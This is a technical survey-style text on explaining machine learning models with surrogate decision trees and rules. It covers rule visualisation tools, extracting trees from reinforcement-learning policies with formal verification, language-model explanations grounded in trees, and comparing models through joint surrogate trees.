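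Yuan and colleagues compared these rules with rules from a single extracted tree on ten datasets, using a minimum fidelity of 85% for both. The datasets had between 874 and 12,545 cases and between 5 and 117 features. On most of the two-class datasets, SuRE's rules covered all the cases with only two conditions per rule, while the single tree needed considerably longer rules. SuRE needed more rules, though about 15 were enough for every dataset except one on obesity levels. On all ten datasets, the share of cases that the rules covered fell markedly as the minimum fidelity approached 90%. A viewer should therefore check how many cases have no rule at all.

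SuRE draws the result as a feature-aligned tree. Each column represents a feature and each row a depth, so a node's position shows which feature its latest condition uses and how many conditions come before it. Within a column, nodes for low values are on the left and nodes for high values on the right. A node's size shows how many cases it covers, its colours show the mix of classes, and its shading marks the cases that the original model got wrong. Lines connect the conditions of each rule.

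In this layout, all the conditions on previous defaults in the lender's income-first tree would be in one column, two in the third row and two in the fourth. A viewer could find them without searching the branches, then follow the lines up to see whom they affect. The shading helps viewers find groups for which the model makes mistakes, not groups for which the rules and the model disagree.

To test whether people can read this drawing, Yuan and colleagues recruited 24 students with machine learning experience, 22 of them graduate students. After an explanation and some practice, the students answered ten questions about a model that predicts loan defaults. For example, they had to state which rule a node represents or click on the node that covers the fewest applications. They answered 233 of 240 questions correctly. This shows that people with a technical background can learn an unfamiliar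 drawing quickly, but most questions were about finding and reading single nodes, and no comparison group used a different drawing.

Seven data scientists, researchers and engineers at a bank then used the whole system for 90 to 120 minutes each. Their task was to write a report on how the loan model behaved, and they said aloud what they wanted to find out. Yuan and colleagues sorted 53 of their questions by type:

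| What the experts wanted to know or do | Questions |
|---|---|
| How features and outputs are related | 21 |
| Which rules or features stand out | 17 |
| What happens if a threshold changes | 6 |
| What a different set of rules would look like | 6 |
| What leads to the model's errors | 3 |

SuRE couldn't change a single threshold, so it didn't help with the third type of question. An analyst could answer those questions by querying the black-box model directly.

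SuRE also shows the same rules as a plain list and as an indented list. Yuan and colleagues added both lists mainly to help people get used to the tree. The experts kept switching between the three views, though Yuan and colleagues had expected them to settle on one. They used the plain list to read complete rules, the indented list to see what follows from a leading condition, and the aligned tree for the widest range of tasks, including comparing different values of a feature.

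The experts almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at a time, although longer rules were on the screen. Two conditions are enough to understand either of the lender's routes to approval, but whom a default affects depends on guarantor, income and job together. If most viewers stop at two, they may not read the lower levels of a deep tree even when it is drawn well, so the analyst should write out important findings from those levels in words.

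### DeforestVis: adding up one-split trees

Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2023), in *DeforestVis*, took the experts' habit as a reason to give up deep trees. Their tool imitates the model with a collection of stumps, which are trees with only one split. A method called AdaBoost trains the stumps in sequence and makes each new one concentrate on the inputs that earlier stumps got wrong. Every stump votes +1 or −1, and the sign of the weighted total decides the output:

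$$\text{output}(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{m} \alpha_m\, h_m(x)\Big), \qquad \alpha_m = \log\frac{1 - e_m}{e_m},$$

where h<sub>m</sub> is the vote of stump m and e<sub>m</sub> is its error rate. A stump that is wrong 10% of the time has a weight of 2.2, one that is wrong 40% of the time has a weight of 0.4, and one that is no better than chance has no weight.

Since each stump uses one feature, the tool can summarize all the stumps for a feature in a single bar chart. The horizontal axis shows the feature's values, divided at the thresholds, and the height of each bar shows how strongly the votes favour one class. The user can see directly where in its range the feature affects the vote. Another chart plots fidelity against the number of stumps to help the user decide how many to keep.

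For a model that classifies breast tumours from nine features, three stumps reached more than 97% fidelity and 11 reached 100%. For a diabetes model with eight features, eight stumps reached just over 90%, and the best collection reached about 96%. Fidelity may be lower on new data or for other kinds of model. The tool measures it on the training data, and both models were Explainable Boosting Machines, which stumps are well suited to imitating because they work mainly by adding up the effects of individual features.

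They are much less suited to models in which features interact. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues acknowledge that stumps might ignore interactions, and the lender's rule shows what this means. These four applicants are enough to prove that no weighted collection of stumps can reproduce it:

| Applicant | High income | Stable job | Guarantor | Previous default | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
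| A | yes | yes | no | yes | approve |
| B | no | no | yes | no | approve |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes | deny |
| D | no | yes | no | no | deny |

Between them, A and B have each feature exactly once, and so do C and D. A stump's vote depends on only one feature, so the votes for A and B must add up to the same total as the votes for C and D. But A and B both get approval, so their total must be positive, while the total for C and D must be negative.

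The best possible collection of stumps for the lender reaches 98% fidelity. It wrongly approves applicants who have a guarantor, a default, and either a high income or a stable job but not both. Because of this 2% error, the share of applicants whose outcome depends on a default falls from 14% to 4%. An analyst who suspects interactions should therefore use stumps for a first look at each feature, then return to the tree or the model itself to see how the features combine.

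DeforestVis also lets users move a stump's threshold and see which training cases change sides. In one example, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues moved a threshold for the tumour data from 0.15 to 0.25 because 0.25 fitted the actual diagnoses better. This makes sense for replacing the model with the stumps, which is one of the tool's purposes. Someone who wants to understand the model should leave the thresholds alone, or at least measure fidelity again after changing them.

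The evaluation consisted of interviews of about 90 minutes with five experts, who saw a demonstration and then explored a heart disease dataset without a set task. All five praised how transparent the tool made the model, but two said it took considerable effort to learn. Others worried about how well it would handle more features, data or stumps. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues put the limit at several thousand cases and several tens of features. The tool handles only two classes.

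### Many trees at once

An analyst who repeats the extraction ten times to check for chance results has ten trees to look at, and a random forest may have hundreds. Drawing them all side by side is rarely practical. VisRuler instead shows every rule from a collection of trees as a dot. A rule sets a lowest and a highest value for each feature, and the program places rules with similar limits close together. This helps the user compare similar branches across many trees, but to see a rule's conditions, the user has to select its dot and read them in another chart.

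Sondag and colleagues group whole trees. Their program compares two trees by matching each rule in one with the most similar rule in the other that predicts the same class, and measuring how much the rules' allowed ranges overlap. The order of the tests along a path makes no difference, but the lender's two equivalent trees would still count as somewhat different because their paths contain different sets of conditions. The program then clusters similar trees and picks the most typical tree in each cluster.

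It draws every cluster in two ways. The Feature Plot has a row for each level of the trees, divided among the features in proportion to how often the trees test them at that level. If the lender's tree were extracted ten times, a top row divided between income and guarantor would show that the root split was partly due to chance. The Rule Plot has a row for each feature and a column for each group of similar rules, with darker shading where more of the rules allow a value. A third view shows the individual trees as node-link diagrams.

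Sondag and colleagues demonstrated the system on a forest that classifies glass into six types from nine features, with 84% accuracy. In two clusters, every tree tested for barium first, and many could classify some of the glass after very few tests. In another cluster, the first test varied between barium, magnesium and sodium, and the rules were much more complicated. A single summary tree would have hidden these differences.

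Two experts who regularly work with machine learning then tried the system. They easily found the most important features, judged the forest's overall performance and named the class with the most errors. They had more trouble explaining how the forest recognizes one class or why it confuses another. They found several possible factors but weren't sure they had seen enough to answer. The less experienced expert also hadn't fully understood how the views were related, and so couldn't judge how well the clusters represented the forest.

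Both initially struggled to understand how the slider for the number of clusters worked, and both found the small charts of correct and incorrect classifications under the Rule Plot hard to read. They relied heavily on the ordinary node-link diagrams to check what they thought they had found. On a standard usability questionnaire they gave the system 70 and 82.5 out of 100, against an average of 68 for other systems, but two scores are weak evidence of how other people would fare.

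The system can handle many trees but not many features or classes, because it gives each feature or class its own shade of colour, and similar shades are hard to tell apart. Sondag and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows which way of drawing a forest works best, because researchers have tested their systems on different data and tasks.

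## Describing how an agent behaves over time

The lender decides each application separately, so a mistake in the extracted tree affects only one applicant. Each action an agent takes affects the state in which it chooses the next one. A robot that turns left instead of right ends up in a different place with different options. An analyst who extracts a tree from an agent's policy therefore needs to know both which action the tree selects in each state and where those actions lead.

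Errors also build up. The lender's five-split tree matches the model for 99.2% of applicants. If a tree matched a policy that closely and its errors were independent, it would get through 200 steps without an error only about 20% of the time. After the first error, the agent may be in a state that the policy would never have reached. Fidelity measured on states the policy visits doesn't predict what the tree does there.

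### A rule for balancing a pole

Cart-pole is a standard test problem in which an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and velocity. The agent earns one point for every step that the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues extracted a seven-node tree from a policy that earns all 200 points. The tree follows a single rule, which is to push right exactly when

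$$\text{pole velocity} \ge -0.286 \quad\text{and}\quad \text{pole angle} \ge -0.071.$$

The velocity ranges from −2 to 2 and the angle from −0.5 to 0.5. If positive values mean "right", the tree pushes right unless the pole is leaning or swinging left by more than a small amount. This makes sense because pushing towards the side where the pole is falling brings the cart back under the pole. The tree earns 152.3 points when it controls the cart, so the rule accounts for much but not all of the policy's success.

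The rule treats left and right differently. When the pole leans right by 0.2 and swings left at a speed of 1, the tree pushes the cart left. A symmetric policy would push right in the mirror image, where the pole leans left and swings right, but the tree pushes left again. Bastani and colleagues saw in an animation of the simulation that the cart moves left at the start of a run, and concluded that the policy had relatively little experience of moving right.

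In their other 2017 paper, Bastani and colleagues extracted a larger tree, with 15 nodes, and found a second missing symmetry. The tree's action depends on the cart's position, although balancing a pole should work the same way anywhere on the track. They suggested this happens because every run starts from a similar position. The cart's position and velocity are then highly correlated, so the policy can use either one to choose an action. The larger tree also treats left and right differently, probably because the pole usually falls left first and the policy mostly acts to prevent that.

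The tree's answers to questions about these symmetries matched the policy's own behaviour. Both explanations are plausible, and both suggest that the policy may fail if the cart starts somewhere else or the pole first falls right. An analyst can test this by starting the policy in those conditions and seeing how long the pole stays up.

### When a small disagreement ruins the result

The workshop paper also compared two 31-node trees extracted from the cart-pole policy. The tree from the paper's own method agreed with the policy on 86.8% of test states, and the tree from CART agreed on 83.8%. At these rates, the trees would choose a different push from the policy about 26 and 32 times in 200 steps. But the first tree earned 190 points and the second only 35.6.

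Where a tree disagrees with the policy can matter more than how often it does. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an extreme example. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, 99 rooms from either end. A prize of 300 points is one step down from the second-to-last room on the left, and a prize of 299.5 points is in the last room on the right. The best policy is to walk left to the second-to-last room and step down. An agent that always goes left agrees with this policy on 99 of its 100 moves but earns nothing, because it never steps down. An agent that always goes right disagrees on 99 of its 100 moves and still earns 299.5 points.

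The same paper introduced an extraction method called VIPER, which deals with both problems: states that the policy never visits and mistakes that differ in cost. VIPER trains a first tree on runs of the original network. It then lets the tree control the agent, records the states that the tree reaches and asks the network which action it would take in each. It adds these examples to the training data, trains a new tree and repeats the process. This part comes from an older method called DAgger. VIPER's own contribution is to sample each state s in proportion to

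$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a),$$

where V(s) is the total reward that the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a. The difference is the cost of the worst possible action. When the pole is upright and nearly still, either push will do, so the weight is small. When the pole is about to fall, the wrong push loses all the remaining points, so the weight is large.

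On a version of the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. A smaller tree is easier to study, but VIPER's trees are smaller because they use fewer splits on states where the choice of action has little effect on the score. An analyst who wants to know how the policy acts in those states should measure fidelity there separately.

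A tree can also get a higher return than the network it imitates, as one did in the 2026 pruning study, so an analyst should report both return and fidelity. The analyst should measure fidelity on the states that the tree reaches as well as on those that the network reaches.

### Proving that a tree never fails

Test runs can't rule out rare failures, but for a tree, a proof sometimes can. Bastani and colleagues proved this for a tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off the walls and ceiling and a paddle has to keep it from reaching the floor. They trained a neural network to play and used VIPER to extract a 31-node tree from it. The network and the tree both played perfectly in test runs.

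Each leaf of the tree covers a box-shaped region of states and selects one action for all of them. The ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces, so the next state can be calculated from the current one with linear formulas, which differ from region to region. The researchers wrote out these formulas for 40 steps, which is enough for even the slowest ball to travel down and back up the screen. They then used Z3, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, to look for a ball that starts in the upper half and doesn't return there. If no such ball exists, every ball that starts in the upper half keeps returning there, so the agent never loses.

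Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The researchers found the region where the tree selected a bad action and added a test at the top of the tree to select a safer one. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. They ran the check again after each change and proved that the agent could no longer lose. Each check took less than five seconds.

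The proof covers the repaired tree, not the network. The original network did not lose from the starting state that Z3 found, so extraction introduced the fault. The researchers also noted that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. Getting the full benefit of the proof therefore requires replacing the network with the tree. Anyone who keeps the network has a list of situations to test it on, but no guarantee.

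A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world. For cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues proved that the pole stays up for the first 10 steps of a 200-step run, using a linear approximation of the physics that works well while the pole is nearly upright. They also looked at stability, meaning that the system settles at its target rather than just staying within bounds. A tree and a network that both earned the full 200 points were not stable, because the reward only requires the pole to stay above a certain height.

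Some properties can be checked without knowing the physics. For any state, a program can compute how far the measurements could shift before the tree selects a different action, by finding the nearest leaf with another action. This took under three seconds per state for the 769-node Pong tree. A similar check on a neural network that played Pong took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the five states, and the researchers stopped the fifth after an hour.

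A tree that a computer can check may still be far too large for a person to read. For example, VIPER's tree for the running half-cheetah had 9,757 nodes and earned 4,014 points, close to the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER because people can't work through a deep tree themselves, even though it is always possible to compute the rules behind an action.

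### Adding outcomes and movement to the tree

A tree that only predicts actions doesn't show how well the agent is doing or where it will go next. *TRIPLETREE* (Bewley and Lawry, 2020) builds a tree that predicts all three. It needs only a recording of the agent's states, actions and rewards in order, so it can treat both the agent and its environment as black boxes.

For every step t in the recording, the program first calculates two more quantities. One is the change in state, which is the next state minus the current one. The other is the value, which is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

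$$V_t = \sum_{k} \gamma^k R_{t+k}.$$

With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full amount.

The program then grows the tree. An ordinary program would pick the split that best separates the actions. TripleTree gives each possible split a combined score,

$$\theta_A \frac{Q_A}{I_A} + \theta_V \frac{Q_V}{I_V} + \theta_D \frac{Q_D}{I_D},$$

where each Q is the amount by which the split reduces the variation in actions (A), values (V) or changes in state (D). Each I is the variation at the root, and dividing by it puts the three on the same scale. The user sets the weights θ. Setting two of them to zero gives a tree for actions, values or movement alone.

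Finally, the program records where the agent goes after each visit to a leaf. If the agent enters leaf A 50 times and goes to leaf B next 40 times, the transition from A to B has a probability of 80%. The program also stores how long those visits lasted. Each visit counts once, even if it lasts 30 steps. The result is a graph of the agent's behaviour, with leaves as nodes and transitions as edges.

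The map can mislead if a leaf combines different kinds of visit. Suppose a robot crosses a room in both directions, between a left door and a right door, and the whole room is one leaf. If half of the visits end at each door, the map will show a robot that enters from the left turning back half the time, though it never does. This is less likely if the splits take movement into account. For example, if the state includes velocity, the program is more likely to put robots moving left and robots moving right in separate leaves.

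Bewley and Lawry first tried the method on a vehicle that accelerates left or right on a straight road with a wall at each end. The state has two features, position and speed, so every leaf is a rectangle on a two-dimensional plot. Colouring the rectangles by action shows where the agent accelerates in each direction, and colouring them by value shows which states lead to high rewards. A third plot uses arrows to show how the state changes, and a fourth shows where the agent spends its time. In one version of the task, the action plot has an isolated patch in which the vehicle accelerates towards the right wall. This is reasonable because the vehicle can't avoid a crash from those states, and it earns extra reward for speed until it hits the wall.

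A single tree that predicted actions, movement and value did somewhat worse on each than a tree built to predict only that one. The difference almost disappeared for actions and movement as the trees approached 200 leaves, but it remained larger for value. Bewley and Lawry therefore gave value a weight of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each.

A program can also use the tree to generate short explanations of the agent's actions. For one state of the vehicle, the explanation listed the leaf's limits, which were a position between 1.1 and 1.32 and a speed between 0.021 and 0.045, and stated that the action would be different at a speed of 0.045 or more. When the action changed on the next step, the explanation gave the reason as the position having reached 1.48. The action apparently stays the same until 1.48, but a reader of the first explanation might think it changes at 1.32. The tree also splits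 where value or movement changes, so a leaf's limits often have nothing to do with the action.

Bewley and Lawry then applied TripleTree to the best-performing agent in a public collection, which controlled a simulated lunar lander with eight state features. They built a tree with 450 leaves from 100,000 recorded steps. The task is symmetric, but the agent earned more reward when it approached from the left. To see why, they used the transitions and the average changes in state to simulate likely routes. When approaching from the right, the lander took a wider path, sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground to reach it. It also tended to overshoot when righting itself from a tilt to the right, but not from a tilt to the left.

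A high total reward hides these faults, as it hid the missing symmetries in cart-pole. An analyst could hardly have found them from the actions alone, because they appear only over a whole landing. However, the simulated routes come from the tree, which predicted movement noticeably less accurately for the lander than for the road. Before reporting such a fault, an analyst should start the real agent from matching positions on the left and right and compare the landings.

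### Answering questions with templates

Many people who work with a robot would rather ask it a question than study a plot. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that answers questions such as "When do you do X?" The system collects the states in which the robot does X and describes them with yes/no statements that people understand, such as "the part is on the belt". It then looks for the shortest logical condition that covers those states and excludes the others, and inserts it into a sentence template.

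This is the same kind of minimization that reduced the lender's tree to two rules. Asked "When do you approve?", the lender's system would answer, "I approve when income is high and the job is stable, or when there is a guarantor and no previous default." Hayes and Shah demonstrated the approach on robots with hand-written logic and on robots that had learned by trial and error, and reported that it helps non-experts diagnose faults.

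The program derives everything in such an answer from the robot's behaviour. But someone has to define the statements and sentence patterns in advance, and the system can only answer questions that fit them. The answer also describes when the robot acts but not the purpose of the action, so the listener has to work out what the robot is trying to do.

### Letting a language model describe the path

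A language model can write more freely and suggest a purpose, but it may invent things. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried to limit this by basing the explanation on a tree, which they extracted from the agent's recorded states and actions using DAgger. When a user asks about an action, the program finds the path for the current state, called a behaviour representation, and turns it into text. A language model then writes the explanation from this text, a description of the task and a few examples.

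The main test was a simulated search-and-rescue mission in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims, some of whom are under the rubble. The researchers wrote the agents' strategies by hand so that they would know the correct explanation of the agents' behavior. In one strategy, the agents help victims and clear rubble as soon as they find them. In another, they explore every room first. In a third, they follow a fixed route and ignore everything else.

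GPT-4 wrote the explanations being compared, some from the path, some from a sample of the agent's states and actions, and some from neither. An expert checked whether each one identified the agent's strategy. The first two rows cover situations in which rescuing first and exploring first would lead to the same action.

| Agent's strategy | With the path | With sampled states and actions | With neither |
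|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 treated agents on a rescue mission as trying to rescue people. That was often right for the first strategy and almost never right for the other two. The path corrected this because it showed which facts the agent's action depended on. If a path tests only whether rooms are unexplored, and not whether there is rubble, the agent is probably exploring. Each figure is based on few explanations (20 in each of the first two rows), but the differences in the last two rows are far too large to be chance.

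The path was less useful for details. For agents that explored first and were still some way from their goal, the explanations identified the strategy 90% of the time but the exact room only 25%. A path also describes only the current decision. When a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted what it would do afterwards 40% of the time when given the path and 75% when given sampled states and actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the language model the current observation as well as the path.

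Twenty-nine university students then predicted what agents would do next, first without an explanation and then with one. Besides explanations based on the path and on sampled states and actions, they saw the path itself as plain text and explanations by a human expert. They did significantly better with the path-based explanations than with sampled states and actions, the plain text or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, this means being right 80% to 95% of the time. (The paper's main text and appendix match these ratios to different comparisons, so only the range is certain.)

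Participants' predictions did not differ significantly in accuracy between the path-based explanations and the expert's. That doesn't show the explanations are equally good, because the test rested on only 16 cases in which a participant was right with one and wrong with the other. When asked which explanation was more helpful, participants clearly preferred the expert's to the path-based ones and the path-based ones to the plain text. They had no significant preference between path-based explanations and those based on sampled states and actions, even though the sample-based ones led to worse predictions. In interviews, some participants said they had liked an explanation despite noticing that it didn't fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of another agent.

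GPT-4 invented far fewer statements when it had the path. With sampled states and actions, it sometimes invented more than it did with no information about the agent's behaviour, probably because it wrote more cautiously without any. The students also marked statements they thought were false, but their marks didn't correlate significantly with the statements that were false, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that people cannot reliably detect inventions. The estimate is very imprecise, so the students may have had some ability to spot them, but it isn't safe to rely on that. False statements didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of the students' predictions, so an explanation that contains errors can still be useful.

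The language models in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may produce fewer made-up details. But the tree may still differ from the agent, and the text may still differ from the tree. Comparing the text with the tree is easier, and a program can do most of it.

### Checking each sentence against the tree

To check an explanation, the analyst divides it into single claims and turns each one into a question that the tree can settle. Suppose a language model writes six sentences about the lender's applicant with a high income, no stable job, a guarantor and no previous default:

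| Sentence | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lender approved her. | Follow her path to its leaf. | True |
| Her guarantor and clean record were enough. | Find every leaf that someone with these two facts can reach. | True, they all approve |
| She needed her high income. | Change her income to low and run the tree again. | False, it still approves her |
| With a previous default, she would have been denied. | Add a default and run the tree again. | True |
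| The lender always approves people with a guarantor. | Find every leaf that someone with a guarantor can reach. | False, it denies 14% of them |
| The lender trusts guarantors more than employers. | No test in the tree corresponds to trust. | Delete it or mark it as a guess |

Checking only that every feature in the explanation appears on the path would miss the error in the third sentence, because her path includes her high income.

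People make these mistakes too. In the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues describe their cart-pole rule as pushing right when the pole is on the right and moving left, or at least not moving right fast enough. If negative values mean "left" for both features, a pole that leans right by 0.2 and has a velocity of −1 fits this description, but the tree pushes left because −1 is below −0.286. The description matches the rule only if positive means "right" for the angle and "left" for the velocity. Running one example through the tree is enough to find the problem.

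A language model can help turn sentences into conditions, but it can make mistakes, so the program should show each condition next to its sentence for a person to compare. Vague words need a definition first. For example, "near the wall" might mean a position below 0.3.

A sentence that passes is true of the tree, but the analyst still has to check it by querying the agent's own policy, preferably on states from real runs.

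An action tree alone is not enough to support claims about what an agent will do later. To check a prediction that the robot will clear the rubble and then turn north, the analyst should start the agent several times in the state where the prediction begins and watch what it does. TripleTree's transitions can give a quick first estimate, but they only cover movements that occurred in the recording.

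Claims about goals are the hardest to check, because the tree doesn't record goals. The analyst can treat such a claim as a prediction and look for states in which a different goal would lead to a different action. For example, to test the claim that the engineer is exploring, the analyst can place it between rubble to clear and an unexplored room. If the engineer keeps going to the rubble first, it is not prioritizing exploration.

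## Comparing models through their trees

A lender that retrains its model, or a hospital choosing between two models, needs to know which people would get a different output and why. Comparing accuracy isn't enough, because a retrained model may treat some groups differently while its overall accuracy stays the same (Nair, Mattetti and colleagues, *What Changed?*, 2021).

Suppose the lender plans to replace its current model with a new one that ignores previous defaults. The new model approves anyone who has either a guarantor or both a high income and a stable job. The two models disagree only about applicants who have a guarantor and a previous default, but not both a high income and a stable job. These applicants make up 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 2.8%, of the total. The current model denies them all and the new one approves them all. If half of them would repay a loan, each model is right for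 half of them, so the two models have the same accuracy.

### Why two separate trees are hard to compare

One way to compare two models is to extract a tree from each and look for differences. The current model gives the same six-split tree as before, with income at the root. For the new model, splitting on guarantor gives a larger gain than splitting on income (0.157 against 0.115), because the new model approves everyone with a guarantor. The new tree, which has three splits, therefore tests for a guarantor first, and tests income and job only for applicants without one.

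The trees look very different side by side. The root has changed and half of the splits are gone, but 97.2% of applicants get the same decision as before. Trees can look this different even when they make all the same decisions, as the lender's two equivalent six-split trees do.

A program can still compare the trees exactly. It pairs every leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other, keeps the pairs with different outputs and checks whether any applicant could reach both leaves. The lender's trees have 7 × 4 = 28 pairs, of which 14 have different outputs. Twelve of those are contradictory, for example because one path requires a guarantor and the other requires none. Two remain:

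- guarantor, previous default and low income (2% of applicants)
- guarantor, previous default, high income and no stable job (0.8%)

Difference regions are the parts of the input space where two trees give different outputs. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) proved in *Entropic Projection Alignment* that leaf regions are enough to describe any disagreement between two trees exactly. But the description can be very long. Two trees with 64 leaves each have 4,096 possible pairs of leaves, one from each tree, and small differences in thresholds create many thin regions that mean little.

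### Growing one tree for both models

Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, avoid much of this by growing the two trees together. The result is a joint surrogate tree. It needs only a set of inputs and the outputs of both models, and the program builds it as follows:

1. Run both models on every input.
2. At each node, find the split that leaves the lowest total impurity when the impurities for the two models are added together. Both trees use this split.
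3. Stop sharing splits at a node if either model gives the same output to every input there, or if one more split would separate its outputs perfectly. From that point, grow a separate branch for each model.
4. Stop at a preset depth.
5. Below each point where the trees separate, pair the leaves of the two branches. Every pair with different outputs and compatible conditions is a difference region.

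For the lender, testing for a guarantor gives a combined gain of 0.100 + 0.157 = 0.257, and testing income gives 0.127 + 0.115 = 0.242, so the joint tree tests for a guarantor first. Haldar and colleagues measure impurity by entropy, which gives the same choice here. Without a guarantor, both models approve exactly the applicants with a high income and a stable job, so their branches are identical.

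The trees separate for applicants with a guarantor. The new model approves all of them, so its branch is a single leaf. The current model's branch tests for a default, then income, then job. Pairing the leaves gives the same two regions as before, but the reader can now see that they arise because only the current model checks for a default once an applicant has a guarantor. The current model's half of the joint tree is the guarantor-first tree from earlier. The model doesn't fix the order of its splits, so the program can choose an order that matches the other model's tree.

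The supplementary material to the paper (2023) gives a real example that compares a logistic regression and a random forest for predicting diabetes. Their separate trees both test blood glucose at the root, with thresholds of 133.5 and 129.5, while the joint tree uses 127.5 for both models. The trees separate at seven points further down, which gives nine difference regions.

A more general version of step 3 lets the user control how readily the trees separate. They do so when

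$$I_A + I_B \le \alpha \, I_{AB},$$

where I<sub>A</sub> and I<sub>B</sub> are the impurities left by each model's own best split and I<sub>AB</sub> is the total left by the best shared split. With α = 1 the trees share nothing. In the experiments, the results hardly changed for values below about 0.5, but the number of regions rose sharply as α approached 1.

### How accurate the difference regions are

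Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets. On each, they trained several kinds of model and compared two pairs, the pair with the largest gap in accuracy and the pair with the smallest. They limited each path to at most six tests. Precision is how often the models really differ on inputs inside the difference regions. Recall is the share of real differences that the regions contain. If the lender's analyst reported only "guarantor and previous default", which covers 4% of applicants, precision would be 70% and recall 100%.

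Across the 26 pairs, separate trees needed an average of 337 rules to describe the differences, and joint trees needed 21. Precision was about the same, but recall was 23% lower in relative terms. These four pairs show how much the results varied:

| Data | Inputs on which the models differ | Separate trees: precision, recall, rules | Joint tree: precision, recall, rules | Combined error of the joint tree's two halves |
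|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 20% | 0.96, 0.88, 70 | 0.96, 0.88, 18 | 3% |
| Telescope readings | 25% | 0.75, 0.58, 363 | 0.75, 0.52, 25 | 17% |
| Home-equity credit | 17% | 0.30, 0.19, 234 | 0.25, 0.06, 15 | 28% |
| Waveforms | 11% | 0.17, 0.32, 725 | 0.10, 0.02, 9 | 37% |

For the waveforms, the joint tree was useless. Marking every input as a difference would have had a precision of 0.11.

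The last column explains most of this. If the trees disagree on an input where the models agree, at least one tree must be wrong about it. False differences can therefore cover at most

$$(1 - F_A) + (1 - F_B)$$

of the inputs, where F<sub>A</sub> and F<sub>B</sub> are the fidelities of the two trees. When this total is much smaller than the share of inputs on which the models differ, most of the regions are real. When it is larger, the regions may consist mostly of the trees' own errors. An analyst can calculate both numbers before reading a single rule. Growing the trees together does little harm here: it lowered fidelity by less than four percentage points for every model but one, a random forest that fell from 56% to 49%.

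Haldar and colleagues also tried splitting the mixed leaves inside the difference regions once more. This raised precision by an average of 11% and increased the number of rules from 21 to 29, but lowered recall by 15%. An analyst with access to both models can more simply generate inputs in each region, run both models on them and discard the regions where the models agree.

In another test, the researchers planted a difference by picking a rule, reversing some or all of the training labels it covered, and retraining the model. The more labels they reversed, the more often one of the difference regions resembled the planted rule. This happened more often with joint trees than with separate trees. However, they counted a similarity of 0.3 out of 1 as a success, so a "recovered" rule could still be quite different from the original.

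The most practical example comes from advertising. A model predicted too many responses from people who didn't own their homes, and the researchers applied a standard method to reduce this bias. The joint tree for the models before and after the correction showed that, for some non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, the corrected model predicted responses that the original had not. The correction had made the excess worse for them. An overall fairness score can miss this kind of side effect. The data were synthetic, generated from a real campaign.

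### Training a tree on the disagreements

If the analyst only needs to know where two models differ, a single tree may be enough. The program labels each input "same" or "different" and trains an ordinary tree on the labels. For the lender, this tree needs four splits and finds the same two regions. It doesn't show how either model treats anyone else, so the analyst has to work out separately that the new model has stopped checking for defaults.

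Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) built a tool of this kind, DeltaXplainer, in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*. On synthetic loan data, they shifted the applicants' age, salary and education, retrained the model and got four rules describing where the two models differed, all for salaries above about 170,000. One rule applied only to people older than 129, because the artificial shift had created such applicants.

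How well the tool works depends on the kind of difference. On electricity data with a large, abrupt shift, seven or eight rules were enough for a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.82. When the researchers added only a little noise, two rules reached a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.25. When they shuffled feature values, which scatters the differences, 550 rules did no better than 12.

Rare differences are a particular problem because a tree that never predicts a difference between the lender's models is still right 97.2% of the time. In experiments by Haldar and colleagues, shallow trees of this kind often missed rare differences completely, but mostly did better than joint trees when the models disagreed on more than half the inputs. In a larger comparison of 90 pairs, the joint tree had the higher F<sub>1</sub> score in 62.

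A language model can also do the comparison. *VERBA* (2025) gives a language model a sample of inputs with the outputs of the two models being compared, and prompts it for the ranges of feature values where they diverge. An analyst can check each range like any other difference region, by running both compared models on inputs inside it.

### Counting features across many trees

Some questions are about kinds of model rather than two particular models, such as why some neural networks perform worse than others. In their workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues trained models on ten random divisions of the data, extracted a tree from each model and counted how often each feature appeared.

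The clearest result was for the breast-cancer feature that reveals the answer, which appeared in all ten trees but at the root of only six. Counting the trees that used it was therefore more informative than checking the roots. Each tree had only three splits and could choose from 32 features, so if the trees had picked features at random, the chance of this one appearing in all ten would be less than one in a billion. The count shows that the forests rely on the feature, but not that it is invalid. The researchers knew it was invalid because a patient's time until recurrence isn't available when the prediction is made.

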